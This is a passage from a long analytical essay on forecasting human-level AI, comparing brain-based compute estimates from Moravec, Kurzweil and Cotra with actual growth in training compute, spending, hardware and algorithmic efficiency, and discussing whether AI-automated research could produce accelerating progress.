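Supercomputers passed most of these thresholds years ago. Bostrom noted in a 2005 postscript that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, above Moravec's estimate and within the period Bostrom had forecast. By 2020 Japan's Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, reached about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, more than every estimate above except Kurzweil's 10¹⁹. Neither machine led to human-level AI. Bostrom saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI by 2005, and in 2008 he gave superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds, less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033.

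Moravec answered that AI researchers did not have such machines. Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but those AI researchers used stayed at around a million instructions per second, because the researchers' budgets shrank as fast as prices fell. In his account, AI began to improve in the 1990s when its computers did. In an exchange published as Hanson and Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing all the rest would therefore greatly speed up progress. This was a good question because the $1,000 budget makes sense only if nobody does this.

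The usual objection is that someone also has to write the software. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves raised this objection in a 2011 MIT Technology Review article, *The Singularity Isn't Near*. They argued that human-level software would require a detailed scientific understanding of human cognition, and that such understanding does not grow exponentially. They described a "complexity brake", in which each further step in understanding a natural system requires more specialised knowledge.

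Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that software had improved exponentially too. His example was a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about one minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 of the speedup, and better algorithms for about 43,000. He also argued that the brain's design can't be as complicated as Allen and Greaves supposed, because the genome that specifies it compresses to about 50 million bytes. He concluded that the brain must repeat the same patterns many times.

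Neither of Kurzweil's arguments fully answers the objection. The planning problem was well defined, and solving it faster gave computers no new ability. The genome limits how long a description of the newborn brain has to be, but a short description can still be very hard to find, as a short password can. Yet Allen and Greaves turned out to be wrong about what engineers had to understand, because language models came from training large networks on text, without a theory of human cognition.

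Carlsmith explains that this was possible because training turns computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to write. More hardware therefore helps solve the software problem too, but training takes much more hardware than the brain comparison suggests. One image-recognition network needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. Moravec foresaw something similar in 1998. He expected factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, to do the learning and pass the results to every robot. But he still based his date for human-level AI on the cheap machine.

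### From the brain's speed to the cost of training

In a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The threshold was now the total compute needed for training instead of a speed. Cotra estimated that total in several ways, most of which still used the number of operations a brain performs per second. Epoch AI summarises them as follows.

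| Starting point for the estimate | Median training compute, in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, feedback within seconds to minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, feedback within hours to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, feedback within weeks to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |
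| All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the chance that all of these are too low. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for 32 years performs about 10²⁴ in total. Cotra's median in the first row is much higher, partly because engineers' designs are often less efficient than nature's. For the last row, she assumed about 10²¹ animals alive at any time, each with the computing power of a tiny worm.

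The three neural-network rows assume a network about as powerful as a brain. They differ in how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the network better or worse. Feedback comes almost at once when the task is answering a question but only at the end of a long project, so learning from long projects takes far more computing. Cotra considered the amount of experience needed to be the largest uncertainty in her model.

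She then forecast three trends. Hardware prices would halve about every 2.5 years until computing was a million times cheaper. Algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the richest country. When she combined them, she got an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030 and 47% before 2050. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

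Cotra has since moved her forecasts earlier. By 2022 her median was about 2040, partly because she had come to think that automating AI research would be enough to bring about the rest. In March 2026 she wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her January forecasts for AI's software skills already looked much too conservative. She had expected that by the end of the year, models would succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert about 24 hours. A model released in February had already reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. She now guessed that models would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, and she gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by then.

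The largest error in Cotra's 2020 model came from underestimating algorithmic progress and had little to do with the brain or hardware prices. According to Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra came fairly close on spending and the price of computing, but she assumed that algorithmic efficiency would rise by about 30% a year, when it has roughly tripled each year. Her main evidence was a single study of image recognition, and she acknowledged spending less time on this part than on any other. Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

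Under the formula from the start of this section, that difference in growth rate moves the date by about ten years. About 12 orders of magnitude separated the AI of 2020 from the middle of Cotra's range. Growth of 3.6-fold a year (0.56 orders of magnitude) covers that distance in about 22 years, by 2042. Growth of 10.7-fold a year (1.03 orders of magnitude) covers it in about 12 years, by 2032. A fuller recalculation, using a 2023 extension of Cotra's model, gave 2030. Faster growth also makes the choice of threshold matter less, much as Kurzweil's steep curve did for the brain estimate. The top and bottom rows of Cotra's table are 13 orders of magnitude apart, which corresponds to 23 years at the slower rate and 13 at the faster one.

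The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the biological comparisons were unreliable and that a new method might make them irrelevant. He also argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. The retrospective found no such change of method so far, but agreed that his reasoning pointed in the right direction. A calculation for one route to AI gives at most a rough upper limit on the date, because another route may be quicker.

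Some newer forecasts don't use the brain to set the threshold. The AI Futures Project estimates the effective compute needed to automate programming from the length of the coding tasks that models can complete. This replaces an uncertain fact about neurons with a measured trend, but the forecaster still has to decide what task length would show that models can automate programming.

### Can the date be right and the mechanism wrong?

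By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their abilities are uneven. The year's evidence in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* includes both a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI and AI's continuing struggles to run a business. Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI once seemed extreme, but is now at the early end of the range that Astral Codex Ten describes as current, from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

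But these systems arrived differently from how he or Moravec described. Developers trained them in large data centres when $1,000 still bought less than a fiftieth of Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ operations per second. Google used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train PaLM, a 2022 language model. At the average price in late 2025, $1,000 of AI hardware would need about 450 years to perform that many operations, even at peak speed with eight-bit arithmetic.

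Kurzweil made two large errors that shifted his date in opposite directions. He expected computing to become much cheaper than it did, which made the date too early. He also measured progress by what $1,000 would buy, which made the date too late, because developers proved willing to spend vastly more. One estimate that Carlsmith cites put the cost of training a leading system at up to $100 million as early as 2020. If the computing speed a dollar buys doubles every two years, a buyer with $100 million can afford a given speed 33 years before a buyer with $1,000.

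Moravec's economic argument for the small budget fails because, as he had noted himself, robots can copy what other robots have learned. Using a supercomputer to imitate one person would waste money, but using it to train a model for millions of people could be worth the cost. Bostrom came closer in a 2000 postscript, where he suggested that the relevant measure was how much computing something like $100 million would buy.

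A forecast can get the date nearly right for the wrong reasons, in which case the date is poor evidence for the method. Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 depended only loosely on the hardware curve, since he expected supercomputers to match the brain by 2010 and allowed another 19 years for software and cheaper machines. Judging a method by its last forecast can also mislead, since Moravec had earlier used the same reasoning to arrive at dates in the 1980s and around 2000.

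The forecasters were right that computing power limits AI. AI improved when researchers got more computing, and ideas that had been around for decades began to work. Moravec held this view when many of his colleagues believed that existing computers were fast enough. The evidence since 2020 supports this general view better than it supports any particular curve, brain estimate or budget.

Whether computing power grows through falling prices or bigger budgets still matters for forecasts, because the two have different limits. At the 2023–2025 pace, computing would take about 29 years to become 100,000 times cheaper. Developers got the same increase in computing power without that wait by spending $100 million instead of $1,000, but they can't do it again, because another 100,000-fold increase in spending would cost $10 trillion.

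## How much of AI's growth in computing comes from better hardware?

Better hardware accounts for about a quarter of the growth in the computing used to train leading AI models, and higher spending accounts for nearly all the rest. Developers cannot keep raising their budgets at the recent pace for long. If spending on training grew only as fast as the economy, training compute would multiply by about 1.5 each year instead of by 5. Investment forecasts suggest that this slowdown could begin around 2028.

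### Money and chips

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year. The performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Compute equals spending times compute per dollar, so the two growth rates together imply growth of 3.5 × 1.49, or 5.2-fold a year, close to the fivefold estimate. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so each factor can be assigned a share of the growth.

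| | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Share of compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on training | 3.5-fold | 0.54 | 78% |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold | 0.17 | 25% |
| Training compute | 5-fold | 0.70 | 100% |

The two shares add up to slightly more than 100% because 5.2 is slightly more than 5. They are approximate, since the periods differ and training costs include more than chips. Epoch AI's ranges for annual growth are four- to sixfold for training compute and 36% to 66% for chips. Combining the extremes puts hardware's share between 17% and 37%, so spending accounts for most of the growth throughout that range.

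Developers used the extra money to run more chips for longer. Epoch AI found that using more chips accounts for 40% to 48% of the growth in compute, depending on how many of the top models the analysis includes. It also estimates that longer training runs have contributed about a third since 2018. That leaves roughly a fifth to a quarter for faster chips. According to the forum post *Slowdown After 2028*, speed rises about 3.55-fold a year from the system that trained GPT-4 in 2022 to the one OpenAI planned for 2026, so longer runs and better use of the chips must account for the rest of the fivefold growth.

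Training runs cannot keep getting longer, because a developer that starts a very long run has to finish it with the chips and methods chosen at the start, and a competitor that starts later with better ones can overtake it. Epoch AI expects this to limit the length of runs from about 2027. If nothing replaced the third of the growth that comes from longer runs, training compute would grow about 2.9-fold a year.

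### A rising budget is not a falling price

Training compute has grown much faster than Moore's law in the loose sense, and faster than even Kurzweil's 2001 curve. The table shows the total growth at each rate from 2020 to 2026.

| | Growth per year | Growth over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every two years | 1.41-fold | 8-fold |
| Chip performance per dollar, at the rate since 2023 | 1.49-fold | 11-fold |
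| Kurzweil's curve | 2.1- to 2.2-fold | 95-fold |
| Training compute | 5-fold | 16,000-fold |

This does not confirm either model, because both describe how much computing a fixed sum buys. A developer with a constant budget would have had only about 11 times as much computing at the end of those six years.

Kurzweil could reply that his equations already include exponentially growing resources. His date for the singularity also depends on the total computing capacity produced rather than on how much one buyer gets. According to AI Impacts' summary of his 2005 book, he expects the singularity in the 2040s, when the computing capacity built each year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. Rising AI budgets therefore fit his theory better than they fit Moore's Law.

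But his equations also make the growth rate of price-performance proportional to those resources, and the recent rise in spending has not increased that rate. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* put the growth in capital spending by the largest cloud companies at about 70% a year. Three years at that pace is a fivefold increase, which should cut the doubling time of price-performance from 1.7 years to about four months. The doubling time has instead stayed near its average since 2016. This test is not decisive, because buying chips differs from paying for research, and research takes years to reach a product.

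Growth in training compute has not clearly accelerated either. Training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI, and that rate is within the range of uncertainty for the period since 2020.

### Getting more from each operation

Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of performance, but they don't change how many operations a budget buys. Gains from better algorithms multiply with gains from using more operations. If a developer uses five times as many operations as before, and a new method needs only a third as many for the same result, the model is as good as one trained by the old method with 15 times the original number.

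The widely quoted figure of three times a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of how well a model predicts text. The compute needed to reach a fixed score halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold efficiency gain per year. Their 90% interval for the halving time is two to 22 months, which corresponds to yearly gains between 64-fold and 1.5-fold.

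The study's lead author, Anson Ho of Epoch AI, has since raised his estimate. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), he guessed about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold. His new figure includes post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason or follow instructions. Other estimates are even further apart. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggested that the rate might be 60-fold, based on the least compute any model had used to reach each level of ability.

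| Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Hardware's share of that growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 8-fold | 19% |
| 3-fold | 16-fold | 15% |
| 10-fold | 52-fold | 10% |

Hardware's share is small whichever estimate is right, but the growth of effective compute is very uncertain. One weakness of the 2024 study is that it assumes all developers had equally good methods at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill calculated that dropping this assumption could make the growth rate up to nine times lower, according to Ho, who calls the objection potentially devastating.

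Much of the gain may also come from better data rather than better algorithms, as Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), though mainly from experience and without detailed evidence. Developers used to train models on raw web text, but now they pay experts to write material or generate it with other models. In distillation, developers train a small model on the output of a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Estimates of progress usually leave out the compute used for the large model, so distillation makes progress look faster than it is for a developer trying to build the most capable model.

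*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* breaks down the fall in the cost of training a model to match GPT-2. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and seven years later a program called nanochat matched it for $73, a 600-fold saving. The post's rough guesses, which happen to multiply to 600, are that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, tuning the software to the hardware 2.5, and better data 8. The post also warns against double counting. If engineers adapt their software to a new chip's shorter number format, the saving may be counted once as better hardware and again as a better algorithm.

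*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar figure of three times a year, but it does not support the 2024 estimate because it concerns the cost of running a finished model. The researchers took the fall in the price of reaching a given benchmark score and divided it by the fall in hardware prices. They used only models that anyone can host, to limit the effect of profit margins.

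Some of the measured efficiency gain may result from higher spending. Ho describes experiments that compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times as much to match one trained with 3 × 10¹⁶. Developers who had switched to transformers therefore became more efficient relative to the old design just by training larger models. The advantage exceeds 20,000-fold when extrapolated to 10²³ operations, but the largest experiments used only about 10¹⁸. If the pattern holds at full scale, slower growth in spending would also slow the measured efficiency gains.

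### What if spending grows by 3% a year?

If spending on training slowed to 3% growth a year, about as fast as the economy might grow, while chips kept improving at their present rate, training compute would grow 1.03 × 1.49 = 1.53-fold a year. Its doubling time would lengthen from about five months to 19. Nearly all of the remaining growth would come from hardware, so the pace would be close to Moore's law in the loose sense. If the gains from specialised chips also ran out and performance per dollar doubled only every 3.7 years, training compute would grow 1.24-fold a year.

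Growth in the world's total computing power would slow more gradually, because developers keep using the chips they already own. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If purchases had been growing 2.5-fold a year for many years and spending growth then slowed to 3% a year, the installed total would still grow about 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.7-fold in the second. Its growth would then approach 1.53-fold a year, ignoring chips that wear out.

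### How soon could that happen?

Investment is still growing fast. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that the market researcher TrendForce expects capital spending by nine large cloud companies to rise 106% in 2026, to $957 billion. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. But several banks expect a sharp slowdown in 2028. The table combines TrendForce's forecast with those collected in Wen Xin's Chinese news report *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (2026) and the UBS figures in Read's *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*.

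| Forecaster | Growth in 2027 | Growth in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| TrendForce (nine cloud companies) | 60% | |
| JPMorgan (AI investment) | almost 100% | slowing sharply, possibly to zero, early in the year |
| Goldman Sachs (large AI companies) | 50% | |
| Morgan Stanley (cloud companies) | | 12% |
| UBS (large cloud companies) | 25% | 6% |
| Capital Economics (AI investment) | | −10% |

Growth of 3% is within the range of these forecasts for 2028. The forecasts deserve only modest confidence, because forecasters disagree widely even about 2027, and TrendForce recently raised its 2027 figure from 50%.

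Arithmetic is stronger evidence that the present pace must end. If chips improve 1.49-fold a year, the industry would have to raise its spending 2.7-fold a year to increase computing fourfold. Spending would rise from $1.5 trillion in 2027 to about $11 trillion in 2029, around a tenth of the world's output. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI starts to speed up the economy dramatically.

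Financing could tighten before then. Capital spending by five of the largest cloud companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow during 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and JPMorgan thinks the bond market is close to its limit. Yet Anthropic's partners borrowed nearly $50 billion for chips and buildings while Anthropic's revenue was still fairly small, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). The chip designer Broadcom guaranteed most of the loans for the chips, but investors also lent $4.5 billion without that guarantee, at 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue roughly tripled in the year to August 2026, to over $40 billion a year. Lenders therefore seem unlikely to force a slowdown on their own while sales keep growing this fast.

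Electricity is a harder limit because power plants and grid connections take years to build. The data centres OpenAI uses had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that capacity kept tripling every year, OpenAI alone would need 154 gigawatts by the end of 2029. JPMorgan expects the entire industry to add 151 gigawatts between 2027 and 2031, at a cost of $7 trillion.

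Because parts are scarce, some of the extra money also buys no extra computing. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects more expensive components to raise the average price of a rack of AI servers in 2027. A shortage of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips depend on would raise the cost of each chip and limit how many chips manufacturers could finish. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that the price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% that year as supply tightened.

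Construction times slow growth even when money and parts are available. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated that each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year between planning and use. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about six months, building a very large data centre takes two to three years, and building a new leading-edge chip factory takes four to five. Investors also want to see returns from one stage before they pay for the next, so longer projects delay each decision. On this estimate, a trillion-dollar computing cluster is delayed from about 2030 to 2035. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, but Epoch AI now puts the typical time for a gigawatt-scale site at about two years.

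Plans for the largest sites may already reflect this. The record for computing power in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The current record is equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips, and Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. The record would then be doubling about every 11 months, unless another site reaches that level sooner.

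Training compute could keep growing for a while after investment slows, because the leading developers can take a larger share of the world's chips. Anthropic and OpenAI together used about 15% to 20% of them at the end of 2025. Raising that share to 80% would multiply their computing four- or fivefold, enough for only a little over a year if training budgets grow 3.5-fold a year. They can also move chips from other work to training, which Epoch AI thought could sustain fivefold growth for one or two years. If investment levels off in 2028, growth in training compute would probably slow between 2028 and 2030.

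### What a slowdown does to AI timelines

The effect on AI timelines depends on how much more effective compute human-level AI needs, which nobody knows. The table shows how long a further 1,000-fold increase would take.

| Efficiency gain per year | Training compute grows 5-fold a year | Training compute grows 1.53-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 3.3 years | 7.7 years |
| 3-fold | 2.6 years | 4.5 years |
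| 10-fold | 1.8 years | 2.5 years |

If efficiency keeps improving tenfold a year, a spending slowdown adds less than a year to the wait. If it improves 1.6-fold a year, the slowdown adds more than four years. The rate of improvement might also fall from tenfold towards 1.6-fold when budgets stop growing, because researchers need computing for their experiments and because some gains appear only in larger models. Moving from the left-hand figure in the middle row to the right-hand figure in the top row would triple the wait.

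*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes a strong link of this kind. It forecasts that the length of tasks AI can complete will grow at a rate proportional to the growth rate of computing. Under this rule, task length in the 3% scenario would grow at about 27% of its previous rate, so a doubling time of four months would become about 15 months. The delays are longest for the longest tasks, because AI would be able to complete the shorter ones before the slowdown.

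This rule is probably too pessimistic, because it implies that progress would stop if computing stopped growing. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 by concentrating on post-training a smaller model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, took the more moderate view that better hardware and algorithms would keep AI advancing but were unlikely to make up fully for slower growth in computing.

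The timing of the slowdown matters as much as its size. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calculates that if training compute grew fivefold a year from 2025 to 2030, developers could train models with roughly 3,000 times as much compute. If growth fell to 1.53-fold a year after 2028, the increase by 2030 would be only about 300-fold. Each further tenfold increase would then take over five years instead of about a year and a half, and progress in the 2030s would depend much more on cheaper chips and better methods. A forecaster who expects a slowdown should therefore assign more probability to the next few years than to the years just after 2030.

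## Could AI that does research bring accelerating growth back?

AI that does research could bring accelerating growth back if it takes over nearly all the work of AI research and each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Published estimates are consistent with either that outcome or a burst of progress that then slows down. AI already speeds up programming at the leading laboratories. Several measures of AI ability have also grown faster since 2024, though a one-time rise in the growth rate explains this about as well as continuing acceleration.

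Kurzweil's feedback was weak in the past because people did the research, and better computers did not increase the number of researchers. If AI does the research, every improvement in chips or software adds to the research workforce.

### Three feedback loops

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, distinguished three ways this could happen: AI improving AI software, AI improving chip technology, and AI and robots producing more chips. An intelligence explosion is a period in which such feedback makes AI progress very fast.

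| Loop | What AI does | Delay before a gain feeds back |
|---|---|---|
| Software | finds better training methods, data and programs | up to several months, for a large training run |
| Chip technology | designs better circuits and manufacturing processes | months to make a new design, years to develop a new process |
| Chip production | builds and runs factories, data centres and power plants, using robots | years: a leading-edge chip factory now takes four to five |

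The chip-technology loop is closest to what Kurzweil had in mind. The software loop would probably start first, because it has the shortest delays, can run on existing chips and can be automated without robots. The production loop is the slowest, but it can continue after engineers run out of ways to improve chips or programs.

### The returns to research

Whether the software loop accelerates depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, measure this with r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software counts as doubled when the same chips can do twice as much research work, either because they run twice as many copies of an AI or because each copy is correspondingly better.

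If S is the level of software and E is all the research effort so far, then

S = c · E^r

where c is a constant. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that nothing else limits progress. Research effort then accumulates at a rate proportional to S, so in suitable units

dE/dt = c · E^r

This is the equation dW/dt = k · W^a from earlier, with r as the exponent. Growth accelerates if r is above 1, stays exponential if r is 1, and slows if r is below 1.

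To double S, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the previous one. But the AI researchers work twice as fast after each doubling, so the next one takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long.

Eth and Davidson work through two cases in which the first doubling takes a month. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much work as the last and 1.35 times as long, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. With r = 3, each doubling takes 1.26 times as much work as the last but 0.63 times as long, so the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. The table adds two more cases, one with steady growth and one with r = 1.4, an estimate from image recognition.

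| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.4 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to a 32-fold gain | 300 days | 152 days | 106 days | 74 days |
| Time to a 1,000-fold gain | 4.5 years | 304 days | 146 days | 81 days |
| Infinite in the equation | never | never | after 169 days | after 82 days |

Even with r = 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year. Eth and Davidson consider this roughly comparable to what leading AI systems now gain in a year from software, hardware and spending together. But this progress would then slow, and the tenth doubling would take over a year.

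No real system would reach infinity, because r has to fall towards zero as software approaches the best that a given set of chips can run. Eth and Davidson think this limit is probably far away. By one common estimate, a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations while growing up, and the largest AI training runs of early 2025 used close to 10²⁶. An AI that learned as efficiently as people do would need less than a hundredth of that computing. The comparison is rough, but it suggests room for at least six or seven more doublings of training efficiency.

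### What have researchers estimated for r?

If research effort and efficiency both grow exponentially, r is approximately the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Efficiency is easier to measure than effort, for which researchers have to use a stand-in, such as the number of people who publish in a field. Eth and Davidson collected these central estimates, several of them from Epoch AI.

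| Field | r | What improved |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | computing needed for training |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | data needed for training |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | efficiency of the programs |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | efficiency of the programs |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 3.5 | efficiency of the programs |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | efficiency on large problems |
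| Computer hardware | about 7 | price-performance |
| GPUs, 2006–2022 | about 5 | price-performance |

The estimate for image recognition is probably the most relevant to AI software. It is based on the number of people who wrote computer vision papers that use neural networks, and its range runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so it does not rule out a slowdown. The figure of 4 for algorithms in general is much cruder. It comes from dividing the median algorithm's improvement of 28% a year by the growth in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates, which was about 7% a year.

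These estimates leave out two kinds of progress, improvements made after the main training run and abilities that earlier models lacked, so Eth and Davidson raise them. Each kind might double r, which gives a range of about 1 to 4. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more computing power every year, and researchers in a purely software-driven explosion would not. The range includes values well below and well above 1, so it does not settle whether growth would accelerate.

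More recent measurements could raise or lower the estimate of r. Epoch AI notes that some earlier analyses assumed software progress was slower than it is. If efficiency improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, r would be about twice as high for the same research effort. But the same analyses ignored innovations that help only in larger models. If much of the measured progress came from such innovations, r would be lower once computing power stopped growing.

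The hardware estimates are consistent with the finding by Bloom and colleagues that chip research has become much less productive, though the two seem to conflict. Each doubling of chip density took more research than the last, but density still doubled 21.5 times between 1971 and 2014 while the number of researchers doubled only 4.2 times, which gives r ≈ 5.

If chips did the research, an r of 5 would produce strong acceleration in the equation. This is the best argument that Kurzweil's feedback could work in future even though it did not in the past. But an r of 5 makes the argument look stronger than it is. Eth and Davidson warn that the hardware figures include gains that came from larger factories and more experienced workers rather than from research. Much of the research budget also went on equipment and experiments, which AI researchers would still need.

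### Experiments need computing

AI researchers test most ideas by training models, and the chips for this are scarce. If there were a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, most of the researchers might have to wait their turn to use them.

How serious this is depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Let K be the computing available for research and L the amount of research labour, both equal to 1 today. Two simple formulas for the resulting research effort R are

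R = √(K · L)

R = 2/(1/K + 1/L)

Under the first formula, a thousandfold increase in labour raises research effort about 32-fold, and further increases keep raising it. Under the second, the same increase slightly less than doubles research effort, and no amount of extra labour can more than double it. In that case, the software loop could not accelerate for long, however large r is.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing that experiments need. If a new method trains the same model with a tenth of the computing, researchers can run ten times as many experiments of that size. They could also learn more from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing. A large AI workforce could check every experiment for mistakes before it starts, stop it as soon as the result is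 clear, and turn to methods that need little training.

These replies work only if small experiments remain informative. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that when the best models are much larger, researchers may learn little about them from tests at today's sizes. Experiments would then have to grow along with the best models, which would cancel the saving in compute. Innovations that help only at large scale add to the problem, because researchers can't discover their value in small experiments. The transformer's advantage over older networks, for example, grew with training compute. The objection therefore seems to show that the software loop would slow considerably, but not that it must fail.

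Extra labour may also add less to progress than its quantity would imply. In July 2026, Epoch AI published an argument by the economist Phil Trammell that progress could be limited by how well millions of AI researchers divide their work and combine the results. Eth and Davidson note that such inefficiency would bring growth closer to a steady exponential, whether r is above or below 1. They expect it to affect AI researchers less than people, because copies of an AI can share knowledge more easily.

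### Some steps resist automation

The limit on programs split across many cores also applies to research. If people still did 5% of the work at their old pace, research could go at most 20 times as fast, however quickly AI did the rest. The equation with r assumes that none of the work is still done at the old pace.

A Google DeepMind system shows how this works on a small scale. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes how language models propose changes to programs and automatic tests select the best ones. The system sped up a key routine for multiplying matrices by 23%, which shortened the training of Google's Gemini models by 1%. The routine must have taken only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that.

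Advocates of the acceleration argument reply that it concerns AI able to do every research task, including the last 5%. That settles the objection only by definition, and it leaves uncertain when such AI will arrive. Until it does, the tasks that are hardest to automate will limit the speed of research.

Training runs take time even if no people are involved, and a new model can't help with research until its training is finished. Eth and Davidson respond that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten runs. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 months. If each takes 75% as long, the total is eight months. Training time would then delay an explosion but not prevent it, provided that the rest of each efficiency gain is large enough to keep r above 1.

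The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, models both when AI that does research will arrive and what happens afterwards. In 2026 the group added training time to its model, which somewhat slowed the predicted progress after coding is automated. One forecaster who helped build the model also sees a 25% chance that unknown steps would stretch the period between automated coding and AI that outperforms top experts to at least six months.

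### What has AI sped up so far?

Both the software loop and the chip loop have started, but the measured gains are small compared with the normal pace of progress. AlphaEvolve found a way to schedule work in Google's data centres that recovered 0.7% of the company's computing capacity, and it removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for a new AI chip. The performance per dollar of AI chips has been growing by about 49% a year.

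In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Google researchers described an AI program that arranged the blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that takes engineers months. They reported that its layouts were as good as the engineers' or better, and Google has used the method for several generations of its AI chips. Other chip-design researchers disputed the comparison. Layout is also only one stage of chip design, and speeding it up does not shorten the months a chip spends in the factory.

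AI has had a larger effect on programming. It now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, but research has sped up by less than that share suggests, because people still have to decide what to build, check the results and wait for experiments. If coding took half of a researcher's time and AI made it four times as fast, research as a whole would go 1.6 times as fast.

Estimates of the speed-up vary widely. The AI Futures Project cites surveys of Anthropic employees in which the typical estimate of the coding speed-up rose from 1.25-fold in September 2025 to fourfold in April 2026. The two estimates are not fully comparable, because the first is a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean. METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measured a speed-up of only 1.04- to 1.2-fold in a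 study of programmers. METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to take part. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated a 1.7-fold speed-up for AI research labour as a whole.

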